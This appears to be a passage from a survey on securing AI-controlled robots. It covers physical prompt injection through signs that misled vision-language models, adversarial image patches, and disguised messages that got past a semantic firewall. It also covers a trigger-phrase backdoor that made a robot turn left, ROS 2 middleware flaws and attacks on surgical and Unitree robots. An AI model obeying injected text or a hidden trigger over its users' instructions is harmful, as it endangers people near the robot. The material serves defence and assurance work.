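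GPT-4o's written explanations indicate that this was not a failure of perception. In one example, the explanation correctly described the vehicle ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. A model's explanation isn't always an accurate account of how it reached an answer, but this one at least rules out the possibility that the model missed the vehicle.

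The text on the signs was a command in the driving task and a false claim about a roof or a car in the other two tasks. A rule against taking commands from strangers might stop the driving signs, but it wouldn't cover a false label, which the model uses as information. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across several models and tasks, so the weakness isn't limited to Burbano and colleagues' signs.

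Robots that ignored all text couldn't be misled by it, but a self-driving car has to respond to a temporary sign held by a road worker. Authentication, meaning proof of who issued an instruction, works in a home with a known group of users. Burbano and colleagues point out that it fails on public streets and in disaster zones, where a robot may need to respond to strangers. They conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its mission and physical situation. UC Santa Cruz lists authentication and mission checks as future work, so the study doesn't measure how well either works.

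### Training models to withstand altered images

Researchers have measured how robust training, which teaches a model to act correctly even when its images are altered, affects robots that misread images. Yin and Zhang use two copies of the same model. One stays unchanged and receives clean images, while the other receives images with a patch and is trained to match the first copy's attention. This training changes only the visual encoder and adds no computing time when the robot runs.

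They tested the method in 2,000 attempts on a real robot arm, with 100 attempts at each of five tasks under each of four conditions. The original model succeeded in 71.6% of attempts without a patch and 23.0% with one. An earlier form of robust training raised success with the patch to 40.6%, and the new form raised it to 67.4%. This is strong evidence that training can protect a robot against one kind of patch.

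None of the four conditions tested the newly trained model without a patch, so how much the training harms ordinary performance on the real arm is unknown. In simulation, the training barely changed the failure rate without a patch, from 23.2% to 23.3%. The trained model still failed 51.4% of the long simulated tasks when a patch was present. The patch does not explain most of those failures, since the original model failed 46.2% of the same tasks without one.

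A defence that works against known patches may fail against a new one. With the earlier training method, the simulated robot failed 27% of its tasks when shown a random pattern, but 97% when shown Yin and Zhang's new patch. Yin and Zhang tested their own method more severely, by designing new patches against the model trained with it. Other researchers might still find a patch that defeats it.

Lu and colleagues also trained their models on simulated sensor attacks. In the best case, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under moderate interference by more than 60 percentage points. But when parts of the camera image were missing or wrongly joined, the trained model still completed only 0% to 36% of tasks, depending on the task set. They report that the training reduced performance on undisturbed tasks by about 3%, which matches the OpenVLA results, but the average drop across all four models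 is closer to 1.4 percentage points. The tests used the same six camera attacks as the training and ran only in simulation, so they give little evidence about unfamiliar interference.

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it ignore information that the robot needs. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found that simple training against misleading lighting taught a model to disregard colour. On a real robot arm, the original model completed 78.8% of tasks that depended on colour under normal light. After the simple training, it completed at most 48.8%. A test that used only the objects' shapes would not have revealed this loss. An improved method that preserved colour information reached 95.0% under normal light and 88.8% under attack. Developers therefore need to test a protected robot on its normal work as well as under attack.

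Training cannot restore information that never reaches the model. Yin and Zhang note that their method does not help when the arm completely hides the object or when light saturates the camera. Those cases need another view or another type of sensor, such as touch.

### Checking plans and actions before the robot moves

Checking the model's output before the robot acts can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. According to *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), RoboGuard uses a language model to translate general safety rules into formal logic for the current scene. An ordinary program then tests the plan against that logic. For instance, a rule against entering a certain area becomes a condition that every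 step of the plan must meet.

The RoboGuard evaluation covered 70 harmful behaviours in three kinds of environment, or 210 cases for each type of attack. The attacks came through requests to the robot, not through false sensor data. If the description of the scene is wrong, RoboGuard's logic may accept a plan that looks safe but is dangerous in the real scene.

Safety filters also block safe tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares filters applied at different stages of a robot's decision. An agent without a filter completed 61.9% of safe tasks.

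| Filter and stage | False alarms | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, at perception | 2.7% | 59.2% |
| EMBGuard, at planning, text only | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| EMBGuard, at planning, with the camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% |

Plans contain verbs such as "cut" that can sound dangerous out of context, which may be why checks at the planning stage raise more false alarms. The camera image supplies some of that context. But the benchmark also finds that adding the image weakens the safety signal and lets more attacks through, so the filter with the fewest false alarms isn't necessarily the safest.

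A delivery robot can also obey every rule about speed and collisions while driving to a stranger's door without authorization. *AuthGuard-R* checks separately whether an action is safe and whether anyone with authority asked for it. In small live tests with language models, it rejected every unauthorized action. The researchers have not yet connected it to a robot or a full simulator, so the tests show that the decision rule can work, but not that a robot using it would do its job reliably.

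### A firewall for language and a false obstacle map

A semantic firewall checks the meaning and form of text before it reaches the language model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev tested one in June 2026 on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's language model chose actions, and other software converted them into ROS 2 commands. The robot could receive text from labels in front of its camera or from speech. Without the firewall, misleading text sent it to the wrong zone in an average of 83.5% of runs across five language models. Those runs failed the task, but the study reports no dangerous movement.

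The firewall first uses a list of rules to check messages for known signs of an injected instruction. It blocks some messages outright and passes other suspicious ones to a separate language model, which classifies them as safe or malicious. If this second stage produces an error, the firewall blocks the message.

It stopped every attack that used a known pattern. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised messages 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%) made the robot do what the attacker wanted. All 58 successes came from two disguises, one that worked in all 30 attempts and another that worked in 28. An attacker who found either disguise would therefore succeed almost every time.

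Both disguises passed the first stage as clean text, so the language model in the second stage never checked them. Adding the missing patterns to the list would stop these two but not every rewording. Sending all messages to the second stage might catch more, but would add delay and possibly cause more false alarms. The firewall blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but with such a small sample the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

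*RIPA* also shows that small experiments can mislead. One attack succeeded in all five runs of a small test, but its success rate over 100 runs was 61%. An attack with that true rate would succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently safer. The model with 70 billion parameters followed every type of injected instruction, while two much smaller ones resisted one type completely.

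A more basic objection to the firewall is that it checks only language. The same robot used another program to summarize its LiDAR readings as a short description of obstacles in eight directions, which went straight into the language model's standing instructions and bypassed the firewall. When Dorzhiev supplied false readings, the robot turned or stopped in response in all 90 runs. In one variant, it stopped even though the description said the way ahead was clear, because the other seven directions appeared blocked.

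The false readings contained no suspicious words for a language filter to find. Checking them against a camera or earlier readings might have caught them, but the robot had no such check. The false readings entered through the robot's internal messages, so the experiment doesn't show that someone could produce them from outside with a laser. Every variant added false obstacles. Removing a real one would be more dangerous for a moving robot, but no variant did this.

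### Limits that don't depend on the model's reasoning

The usual reply to this objection is that filtering language is only one layer of protection, and that physical limits on motion don't depend on the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) draws the same conclusion from earlier work, including a method that constrains a robot's behaviour whatever its language model outputs. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) explains the general approach, called runtime shielding. A separate monitor predicts whether the next action would break a limit and, if so, changes the action or hands control to a trusted backup before the robot moves. Shielding works the same way however developers trained the main model.

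*VLSA* (2025) applies this to robot arms. It uses a function h that is zero or positive when the arm is at a safe distance from an obstacle and negative when it is too close. The filter chooses the command u closest to the one the VLA model proposed:

minimize ‖u − u_model‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and α sets how strict that limit is. Commands within this limit pass through unchanged. In a simple case, h is the distance left before the arm reaches a 5-centimetre safety zone, and α(h) is 2h per second. The arm may then approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when 10 centimetres are left, but at only 2 centimetres per second when 1 centimetre is left, and it must stop at the edge of the zone.

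The filter applies this limit regardless of why the model proposed the movement, but bases it on an estimate of where the obstacle is. *VLSA* builds the function h from the camera image and the instruction. If interference hides an obstacle from the camera, the filter may have nothing to avoid. A collision monitor that reads the same LiDAR as the planner has the same weakness.

Fixed limits on speed, force and reach depend on less information. Sensors in the joints can measure the arm's movement without using the camera or the obstacle map. The energy of a moving arm is

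E = ½mv²

where m is its effective mass and v is its speed, so halving the speed limit cuts the energy of a possible collision to a quarter. This protection would apply equally to a blinded camera, a printed patch or a misleading sign. It also slows the robot during normal work, and even a slow arm can drop a heavy object or crush a hand against a table if the force limit is too high.

Physical limits do little to prevent harm when a robot performs the wrong action slowly or gently. An arm can pick up the wrong medicine within its speed limit, and a robot that stops because of a false obstacle map breaks no limit on motion. A drone may also descend smoothly onto the wrong roof. To prevent that landing, the drone needs to check the roof itself, for example with a depth sensor that can detect debris without relying on the text of any sign.

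## Robot middleware: false messages between sensors and motors

A depth sensor can keep a drone off a cluttered roof only if its readings reach the planner unaltered. Middleware carries those readings, as well as the commands to the motors. A false message can come from a sensor fooled by something in its surroundings, or from an intruder who sends messages directly to the robot's software.

### One scan on its way through ROS 2

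ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. In the warehouse robot, a LiDAR scan leads to movement in three steps:

1. The LiDAR's driver packs the distances into a standard format and publishes them on the topic for scans.
2. The Data Distribution Service (DDS), the communication standard that ROS 2 uses by default, delivers a copy to every node that subscribes to that topic.
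3. The robot's services, planner and controller process the scan, and DDS delivers the resulting velocity command to the motor driver on another topic.

In Feng and colleagues' four-layer scheme, topics like these form the boundary between the middleware and the decision software. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *SROS2* that, unless a developer changes the default, DDS lets any program join the exchange without proving its identity. Such a program could publish a false scan or a forged velocity command.

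### What a check can establish

A receiving node can check five things about a message. The table applies these checks to a scan from a genuine LiDAR that has been spoofed with a laser, and to a velocity command from an intruder without cryptographic keys.

| Check | What it establishes | Scan from the fooled LiDAR | Intruder's velocity command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The software can read the message | Passes | Passes if well formed |
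| Identity | A holder of the right key sent it, and nobody has changed it | Passes | Fails |
| Permission | That sender may publish on this topic | Passes | Fails |
| Freshness | It is recent, and not a copy of an old message | Passes | Passes if new |
| Physical plausibility | Its content fits other measurements or a model of the machine | May fail | May fail |

The identity check relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key:

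tag = MAC(key, message)

The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. If anyone has changed the message on the way, the tags almost certainly won't match. A match therefore shows that someone with the key sent exactly these numbers. The calculation doesn't check whether the numbers are accurate, such as whether there is really a pallet in the aisle.

A sensor can send false readings without being attacked. The Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery, moves its joints through cables and estimates their angles from its motors. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, analysed a six-hour recording of the robot carrying a 500-gram load. As the cables stretched, one joint's reported angle drifted 0.8 degrees from the angle an external sensor measured. By the study's conversion, that is roughly 6 millimetres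 at the tip of the tool. Authenticating the messages would not have prevented this error, because the robot itself had sent them.

Correct sensor readings can also cause harm if they arrive late. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a walking robot that balances with a gyroscope. An attacker could make the robot fall by delaying the gyroscope's messages, without changing the readings.

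An intruder who can publish middleware messages chooses the values and can repeat them in every frame, which in SEPG's terms means high precision and high continuity. A phantom created with a laser, by contrast, may flicker from frame to frame. If the intruder can also falsify several sensors' messages at once, comparing the sensors offers no protection. Authentication can block this intruder, but it has no effect on the laser.

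### SROS2 and its weak points

SROS2 is a set of tools for enabling the optional security functions of DDS. Each participant gets a certificate signed by a common authority and uses it to prove its identity to other participants before exchanging data. A permissions file lists the topics each participant may publish or subscribe to. DDS then encrypts the messages and adds authentication tags.

SROS2 assigns keys and permissions to an enclave, which the developer can define as a single node, a whole robot or a fleet. Authentication therefore shows only which enclave sent a message. If the whole robot is one enclave, a compromised camera driver can publish velocity commands, and the motor driver will accept them as authentic and permitted. If the camera driver has its own enclave, with permission to publish only images, it can still send false images but cannot command the motors.

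The tools can also write the permissions automatically by recording which nodes communicate in a running system. This saves a lot of work, but it also permits any unwanted connections present during the recording.

The reported flaws mostly concern who holds keys and permissions. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports three design flaws, found by Deng and colleagues in 2022, that let participants keep access they should have lost. It also describes tampered copies of the SROS2 tools that leak keys while creating them, which lets an intruder impersonate a genuine node. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) pointed out that DDS security relies on the operating system being intact but does not keep checking that it is.

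Each flaw needs a different fix. Leftover access ends only when every participant learns that the permission is no longer valid and refuses it. After a leak, the operator has to replace the keys and the tool that leaked them. Neither measure helps if an intruder controls the operating system and can use the genuine keys. Detecting such an intruder requires a check from outside the operating system, such as one by a security chip that verifies the software.

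*Securing Swarms* (2025) concludes that SROS2 alone does not guarantee security and argues for programs that detect abnormal message traffic, although researchers have few datasets for developing them. Many systems may lack even basic protection. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites a count of more than 643 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. The count doesn't show how many controlled robots.

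### Commands and feedback in a surgical robot

The best-known experiments on false messages used the Raven II, a surgical robot that was not in clinical use. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues altered, delayed and dropped messages between the operator's console and the robot (*To Make a Robot Secure*, 2015). Their 20 participants were engineering and computer science students who used the robot to move rubber blocks.

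Delay alone made the task take much longer. Three participants who finished in 33 to 65 seconds without added delay took between 72 and 745 seconds with various kinds of delay. The robot's simple freshness check ignored messages that arrived out of order, so when the researchers shuffled the messages, it discarded many of them and the arm moved jerkily. A single false message could also trigger the emergency stop, which protects people from a runaway arm but could interrupt an operation at a dangerous moment.

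Participants noticed the jerky movement at once. Bonaci and colleagues expected false feedback, such as altered video, to be harder to notice, because the surgeon would respond correctly to a false view. The operator of the headset-controlled arm was similarly responding to a false view.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, assumed that malicious software was already on the robot's control computer. That computer checked each motor command against fixed limits before sending it to the motor electronics, and the software changed commands after the check. The altered commands kept the correct format and still came from the genuine control program. The robot's arm jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds.

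Their safeguard predicts what a command would do before the motors receive it. It models the motors and the three joints that contribute most to the tool's position. In simplified form, the faster of two versions calculates

next velocity = velocity + acceleration × Δt

next position = position + velocity × Δt

where Δt is 1 millisecond and the acceleration follows from the motor command and the arm's mechanical properties. If the tip would jump by more than a millimetre within 1 or 2 milliseconds, the safeguard can hold the arm in its last safe state or stop the robot.

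| Altered messages | Detector | Dangerous cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's input | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Surgeon's input | Model of the arm | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |
| Motor commands | Model of the arm | 99.8% | 11.8% |

The study reports an average accuracy of 90% for the model, compared with 85% and 91% for the robot's existing checks in the two cases. The model's main advantage is that it detected many more of the dangerous commands, and did so before the arm moved, although it also raised more false alarms. These results come from 3,286 simulated runs, and the researchers repeated representative attacks on the real arm. Ordinary feedback control also helped. Small errors in the motor commands had no effect on the arm unless they lasted for dozens of control cycles.

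### False feedback and the limits of plausibility checks

A model that predicts the arm's next position has to start from its current one, which it gets from the robot's own feedback. If that feedback is false, the prediction is wrong too. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues examined this gap in September 2026 by adding false values to recordings from a real Raven II. One of their checks compares each joint's reported movement with the force of its motor:

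r = Δq − (a·τ + b)

Here Δq is the reported movement since the last reading, τ is the motor's torque, and a and b are constants measured in normal operation. A large r means that the torque does not explain the reported movement. A second check compares the reported position with the commanded one. The table gives the smallest tool-tip error that each check could detect.

| Where the false value enters | Does the arm really go wrong? | Movement against force | Reported against commanded position |
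|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded position | Yes | Not detected | 2.85 mm |
| Motor command | Yes | Not detected | 0.53 mm |
| Reported position | Not at first | 0.81 mm | 1.35 mm |

The researchers treat 1 millimetre as the largest acceptable error in surgery. Neither check detects false messages at all three entry points before the error exceeds that limit. Even together, they detect a false commanded position only when the error is almost three times the limit, because the arm follows the false command closely and its reported position soon matches the commanded one. A more responsive controller makes this kind of error harder to detect.

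Even these figures are optimistic, because they mark the point at which a disturbed stretch of data scores higher than a normal one 90% of the time, with no limit on false alarms. A monitor that judges consecutive 227-millisecond stretches makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. The researchers found no setting at which a separate, learned detector worked once they limited its false alarms.

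The cable stretched far too slowly for either kind of detector to register. The researchers could detect the resulting drift, down to 0.65 millimetres, only with an external sensor and hours of data. An attacker who knew how the robot's cables were connected could evade that check too by falsifying two readings together.

### A translation step that stops some errors

When a language model controls a robot, another program or a second step has to turn its output into a command that the middleware can deliver. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested whether corruption in the output carries over into the command. They assumed that a developer had unknowingly installed a tampered add-on for the model. The add-on worked normally until a certain phrase appeared in an instruction, and was then designed to make the robot turn left, whatever the user had asked for.

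In one version, the add-on corrupted a free-text description of the movement. The model then had to write a command in the robot's fixed format, and that command usually still matched the user's original request, so the robot did what the user wanted. In the other version, the add-on corrupted the formatted command directly. The robot's software accepted it, and the attack succeeded about 83% of the time on average across four models. More than 93% of ordinary instructions still worked, so routine testing could easily have missed the problem.

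The translation step worked as a safeguard, though nobody had designed it as one, probably because the model returned to the user's request when it wrote the command. A translator that saw only the corrupted description might have passed the error on. A pathway map should therefore show what information each translation step uses, as well as the format it requires.

The formatted command would also pass most of the checks in ROS 2, because it is readable and recent and comes from a node with permission to send commands. Xie and Wei-Kocsis added a check in which a second language model compared the command with the user's instruction, which cut the attack's success rate to about 20%. The check would not detect a false sensor reading, since a command can match the instruction and still send the robot into an obstacle that its sensors missed.

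### The time a check takes

The second language model raised the delay from under 1 second to 8 or 9 seconds. With that delay, a warehouse robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would travel more than 3 metres before responding to a stop instruction. Checks inside a motor control loop must be thousands of times faster.

| Check | Computing time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues' model of the arm | 0.011 milliseconds | 1 millisecond per control cycle |
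| Zhang, Afroze and colleagues' learned detector | 0.662 milliseconds | 1 millisecond per control cycle |
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis's second language model | Roughly 8 seconds | Depends on the task |

The learned detector fits into the cycle with a third of a millisecond to spare, but that measurement excludes the time ROS takes to pass it the data. It also analyzes 227 milliseconds of data at a time, so it reports most errors after the arm has moved. Even with an earlier warning, a surgeon could not react within tens of milliseconds, although an automatic stop could.

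Published opinions differ on how much cryptography affects a robot's performance, but they concern different parts of the robot. Bonaci and colleagues found that existing security measures had no significant effect on performance when protecting the network link to the surgeon, where some delay is normal. Alemzadeh and colleagues warned that encryption might add too much delay to the 1-millisecond loop that drives the motors. A developer therefore has to measure the delay on the link that needs protection.

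Giaretta and Loutfi argue that a robot should distinguish essential devices from those it can do without, so that it can respond sensibly when a check fails. A robot with two LiDARs can ignore a suspect one if the other is enough, but it may have to stop if it needs both.

### Ten flaws in a commercial robot

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) reports ten security vulnerabilities in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that universities, companies and hobbyists use.

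| Part of the system | Flaws | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control modules | 5 | Wireless setup, network connections and remote login |
| Core components | 4 | The AI's conversation filter, the phone app's control channel and records of who owns the robot |
| Expansion interfaces | 1 | Unprotected access to the robot's firmware through a physical port |

Several of the flaws undermine the identity check, and none is in a sensor, despite the name of the first group. Every Go2 used the same built-in key during setup, so having the key did not prove that a phone belonged to the owner. The phone app also forwarded movement commands from other apps on the same phone without checking where they came from, so the robot received them as messages from the genuine app.

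Only some of the flaws lead directly to movement. The conversation filter blocked inappropriate requests in English but let similar ones through in Chinese. The published example of this produced offensive talk but no movement. The study identifies ways to break into the robot but does not measure how often they would cause a collision or injury.

The paper doesn't mention reporting the flaws to Unitree or any response from the company. Unitree had responded to an earlier disclosure that overlaps with the paper. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025 about flaws in the Bluetooth setup of several models. They published their findings in September, after Unitree had stopped replying. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would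 release them soon. That statement came before the December paper, so it doesn't show whether the company has fixed all ten flaws.

In February 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) recorded that several versions of the Go2's firmware had no DDS authentication or permission check on one topic. Someone on the same network could use that topic to plant a program that would later run with full control of the robot's computer. This attack starts in the middleware and needs no false sensor reading. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes weak protection of firmware updates in the Go2 and other models, so a robot might accept an altered update as genuine.

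In August, a researcher disclosed two further flaws that allow full control of a robot, both in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026), Unitree had reportedly patched a related flaw in its cloud service, but nobody had publicly confirmed a firmware version that fixed the robot itself.

The protections that these robots lacked have existed for years, so part of the problem is getting manufacturers to use them. Methods for combining them with sensor checks are less developed. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies and found that about a third dealt with ROS or DDS, generally without examining how a false message affects sensing, planning and movement. It recommends authenticating messages, validating sensor data before planning, and setting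 hard limits in the controller.

Owners can take some precautions themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree owners should use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. These steps make it harder for an outsider to send the robot a false message, but a LiDAR on the robot could still detect a pallet that isn't there.

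## Using pathway maps in safety and security assurance

Isolating a robot's network blocks one route to its motors but leaves its LiDAR exposed to false light. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the robot has to judge all the routes together. Engineers often do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. A pathway map provides much of the argument's structure. The map alone only lists ways things could go wrong, and it becomes evidence when someone tests its links.

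### From map to evidence

The analyst starts with a harm specific enough to show in a test. For example, "the robot drives into a person standing in the aisle" specifies the machine, the event and the place, while "the robot is unsafe" is too vague. The analyst then works backwards through the causes. The robot keeps its speed because the planner finds a clear route, the planner finds one because the cost map is empty, and the cost map is empty because the LiDAR gets no usable return from the person.

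Each link needs a safeguard, and each safeguard needs a test with a pass mark that the analyst sets in advance. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, recommend measuring the planning stage and the physical outcome separately, then comparing them:

transfer ratio = rate of harmful outcomes / rate of harmful plans

Suppose interference makes the planner produce a route through a test dummy in 40 of 100 runs, and the robot hits the dummy in 10 of those 40. The ratio of collisions to bad routes is 0.25, so something after the planner prevented a collision in the other 30 runs. If a separate stop function prevented them, the analyst has evidence for a safeguard. If the robot drifted off its route and missed the dummy, there is no safeguard, and the ratio could be much higher in another aisle.

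A test of a fallback must also measure its speed, because even a completely reliable stop won't protect a person if it takes two seconds and the machine will reach them in one. Feng and colleagues propose injecting faults and recording both how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes.

The analyst also records the assumptions behind each test, such as a clean lens, a dry floor or a locked building. Each assumption needs an owner and a way to detect when it is no longer true. For example, if the assurance case relies on strangers being unable to get near the robot, the warehouse manager has to reopen the case before letting visitors in.

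Monitoring continues after deployment. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift accident in which an AI emergency brake fails to recognize a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. In this scenario, there are no records to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A pathway map shows the designer what to record: the sensor reading, the detection, the plan and the brake command, each with a timestamp. Investigators can then find the first link that went wrong.

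### An assurance case for a headset boundary

A claim such as "the headset warns its wearer before they leave the cleared area" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify how early the warning must come, how fast the wearer may move or what may be happening to the sensors. A testable version would be "When a wearer walks at up to 1 metre per second, the warning appears early enough for them to stop inside the boundary, even if someone interferes with a motion sensor."

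Let w be the distance inside the boundary at which the warning should appear. The claim holds if

w ≥ e + v × t

where e is the error in the headset's position estimate, v is the walking speed, and t is the time the headset takes to show the warning plus the time the wearer takes to stop. If t is half a second, a wearer walking at 1 metre per second needs half a metre plus e.

| Link that must hold | Safeguard | Test | Evidence so far |
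|---|---|---|---|
| The stored boundary matches the cleared floor | Setup instructions | Compare boundaries that ordinary users draw with the real furniture | Depends on the wearer |
| The position error stays below e | Cameras correct the motion sensor | Walks with and without interference, checked against motion capture | Good without interference, unfavourable with it |
| The warning appears at distance w | Software compares the position with the boundary | Repeat for every software version and boundary mode | Varies by mode |
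| The wearer stops in time | Grid or camera view | Timed trials with people who don't expect a warning | Very little |

Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the second link can fail under interference, although the Quest 3's average error over a path was 4.5 centimetres. With that average error, the wearer needs about 55 centimetres of warning, so the headset passes if the designer sets w at 60. But in the boundary experiment, interference made people walk about 60 centimetres too far. With an error that large, the warning would appear at the boundary itself, and the wearer would stop half a metre outside it.

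More testing in normal conditions wouldn't settle the matter. When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 successful walks, the rate of late warnings is therefore probably below 1%, but only for walks like those. The claim depends on a different quantity:

P(late warning | interference), not P(late warning | normal conditions)

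Even ten thousand normal walks would not reveal the first of these. Tracking is accurate in normal conditions because the motion sensor's errors are small enough for the cameras to correct, and interference makes them too large.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case. The manufacturer can respond to this one by narrowing the claim to rooms where nobody is interfering with the sensors. That may be reasonable in a private home, because the published disturbances worked only from a couple of metres away, but it is harder to defend in a public arcade. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should know about it.

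Alternatively, the manufacturer can add a safeguard and repeat the tests under interference. One safeguard is an empty strip of floor outside the boundary, which needs no position estimate. Another could be a program that compares the motion sensor with the cameras and shows the real room when they disagree, provided it reacts within the time that t allows. Jiang and colleagues haven't shown that their vibrating headset warns people that quickly.

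### How far a robot must stay from a person

A robot arm near people has to begin stopping while a person is still far enough away, which industry calls speed and separation monitoring. Marvel and Norcross write in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that external observer systems built into the work area provide this function. The robot's safety therefore depends on a distance that another device measures.

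Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, below which the robot must already be stopping. The values here are illustrative and based on a robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds.

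| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
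| S_p | Total | 1.25 m |

The figure of 1.6 metres per second is a standard walking speed, which DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also uses for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. The formula's status changed in 2025, when the robot standard ISO 10218-2 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, according to its contents and foreword (ISO, 2025). The standard now covers the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow that annex.

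If interference makes the sensor overstate the distance by 0.30 metres, the robot starts to stop when the sensor reports 1.25 metres but the person is really 0.95 metres away. The 1.25 metres includes an allowance of 0.10 metres for measurement uncertainty. The other terms need 1.15 metres, so the robot starts to stop 0.20 metres too late. If ordinary measurement errors have already used up the allowance, it starts to stop 0.30 metres too late.

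A shortfall doesn't always mean a collision. The person and the robot together cover 0.95 metres before the robot stops, so a person walking at full speed would reach it just as it came to rest. If the person's hand is 0.20 metres ahead of the point the sensor detected, the hand meets the arm about 0.38 seconds after the stop begins, while the arm is still moving at about 0.15 metres per second. Someone walking at half that speed with their hand out would have 0.20 metres to spare. The harm from contact depends on the arm's mass and what it is holding.

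The two uncertainty terms describe how accurately the equipment measures positions when it works as intended. Using them as protection against interference repeats the mistake in the headset case. A larger allowance helps only if the false reading has a known limit, and the stereo camera attack described earlier made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away than they were. Few factories have room for an allowance that large. It would be more practical to add a second measurement that the interference doesn't affect, and to stop the equipment whenever the two disagree.

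The other terms also contain assumptions that an analyst should record. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the separation is about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed. If the robot used the shorter separation and a sensor overstated the person's distance by 0.30 metres, the robot would start braking when the person was 5 centimetres away.

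Stopping time can be the weakest assumption. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a simpler formula for a light curtain, a set of beams that detects someone entering the robot's area. A walking humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards the person. The paper therefore uses the worst measured stopping time and restricts the robot's speed and route. It describes the result as a bounded value, "not a certified separation", and claims no certified reliability for the robot's part of the stopping process.

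Changes that improve efficiency can add links to the pathway map. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose letting a robot arm keep a shorter distance from driverless vehicles than from people, using thermal cameras to distinguish the two. In their tests, the cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away. The arm would stop less often for passing vehicles, but if the software mistook a person for a vehicle, the arm would keep only the shorter distance from that person. Clothing makes this mistake harder to rule out because it hides much of the body's heat.

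### Where to put the safeguards

Separation monitoring acts late in the pathway, just before a movement would cause harm, and many researchers favour placing defences there. Liu and colleagues collected records up to 15 August 2026 on robots and similar systems controlled by foundation models, and found 58 of attacks and 61 of defences.

| Stage | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
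|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state, such as positions and obstacles | 4 | 8 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Action and skill interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |

Perception and action each appear in half of the attack records, while three quarters of the defences cover action. One record can count at several stages, so the columns add up to more than 58 and 61. As Liu and colleagues stress, the counts measure what researchers have studied, not how often attacks happen. Only two defences cover middleware, so a developer looking for a tested safeguard there will find few to choose from, but this doesn't show that middleware is safe or that it is the most urgent problem.

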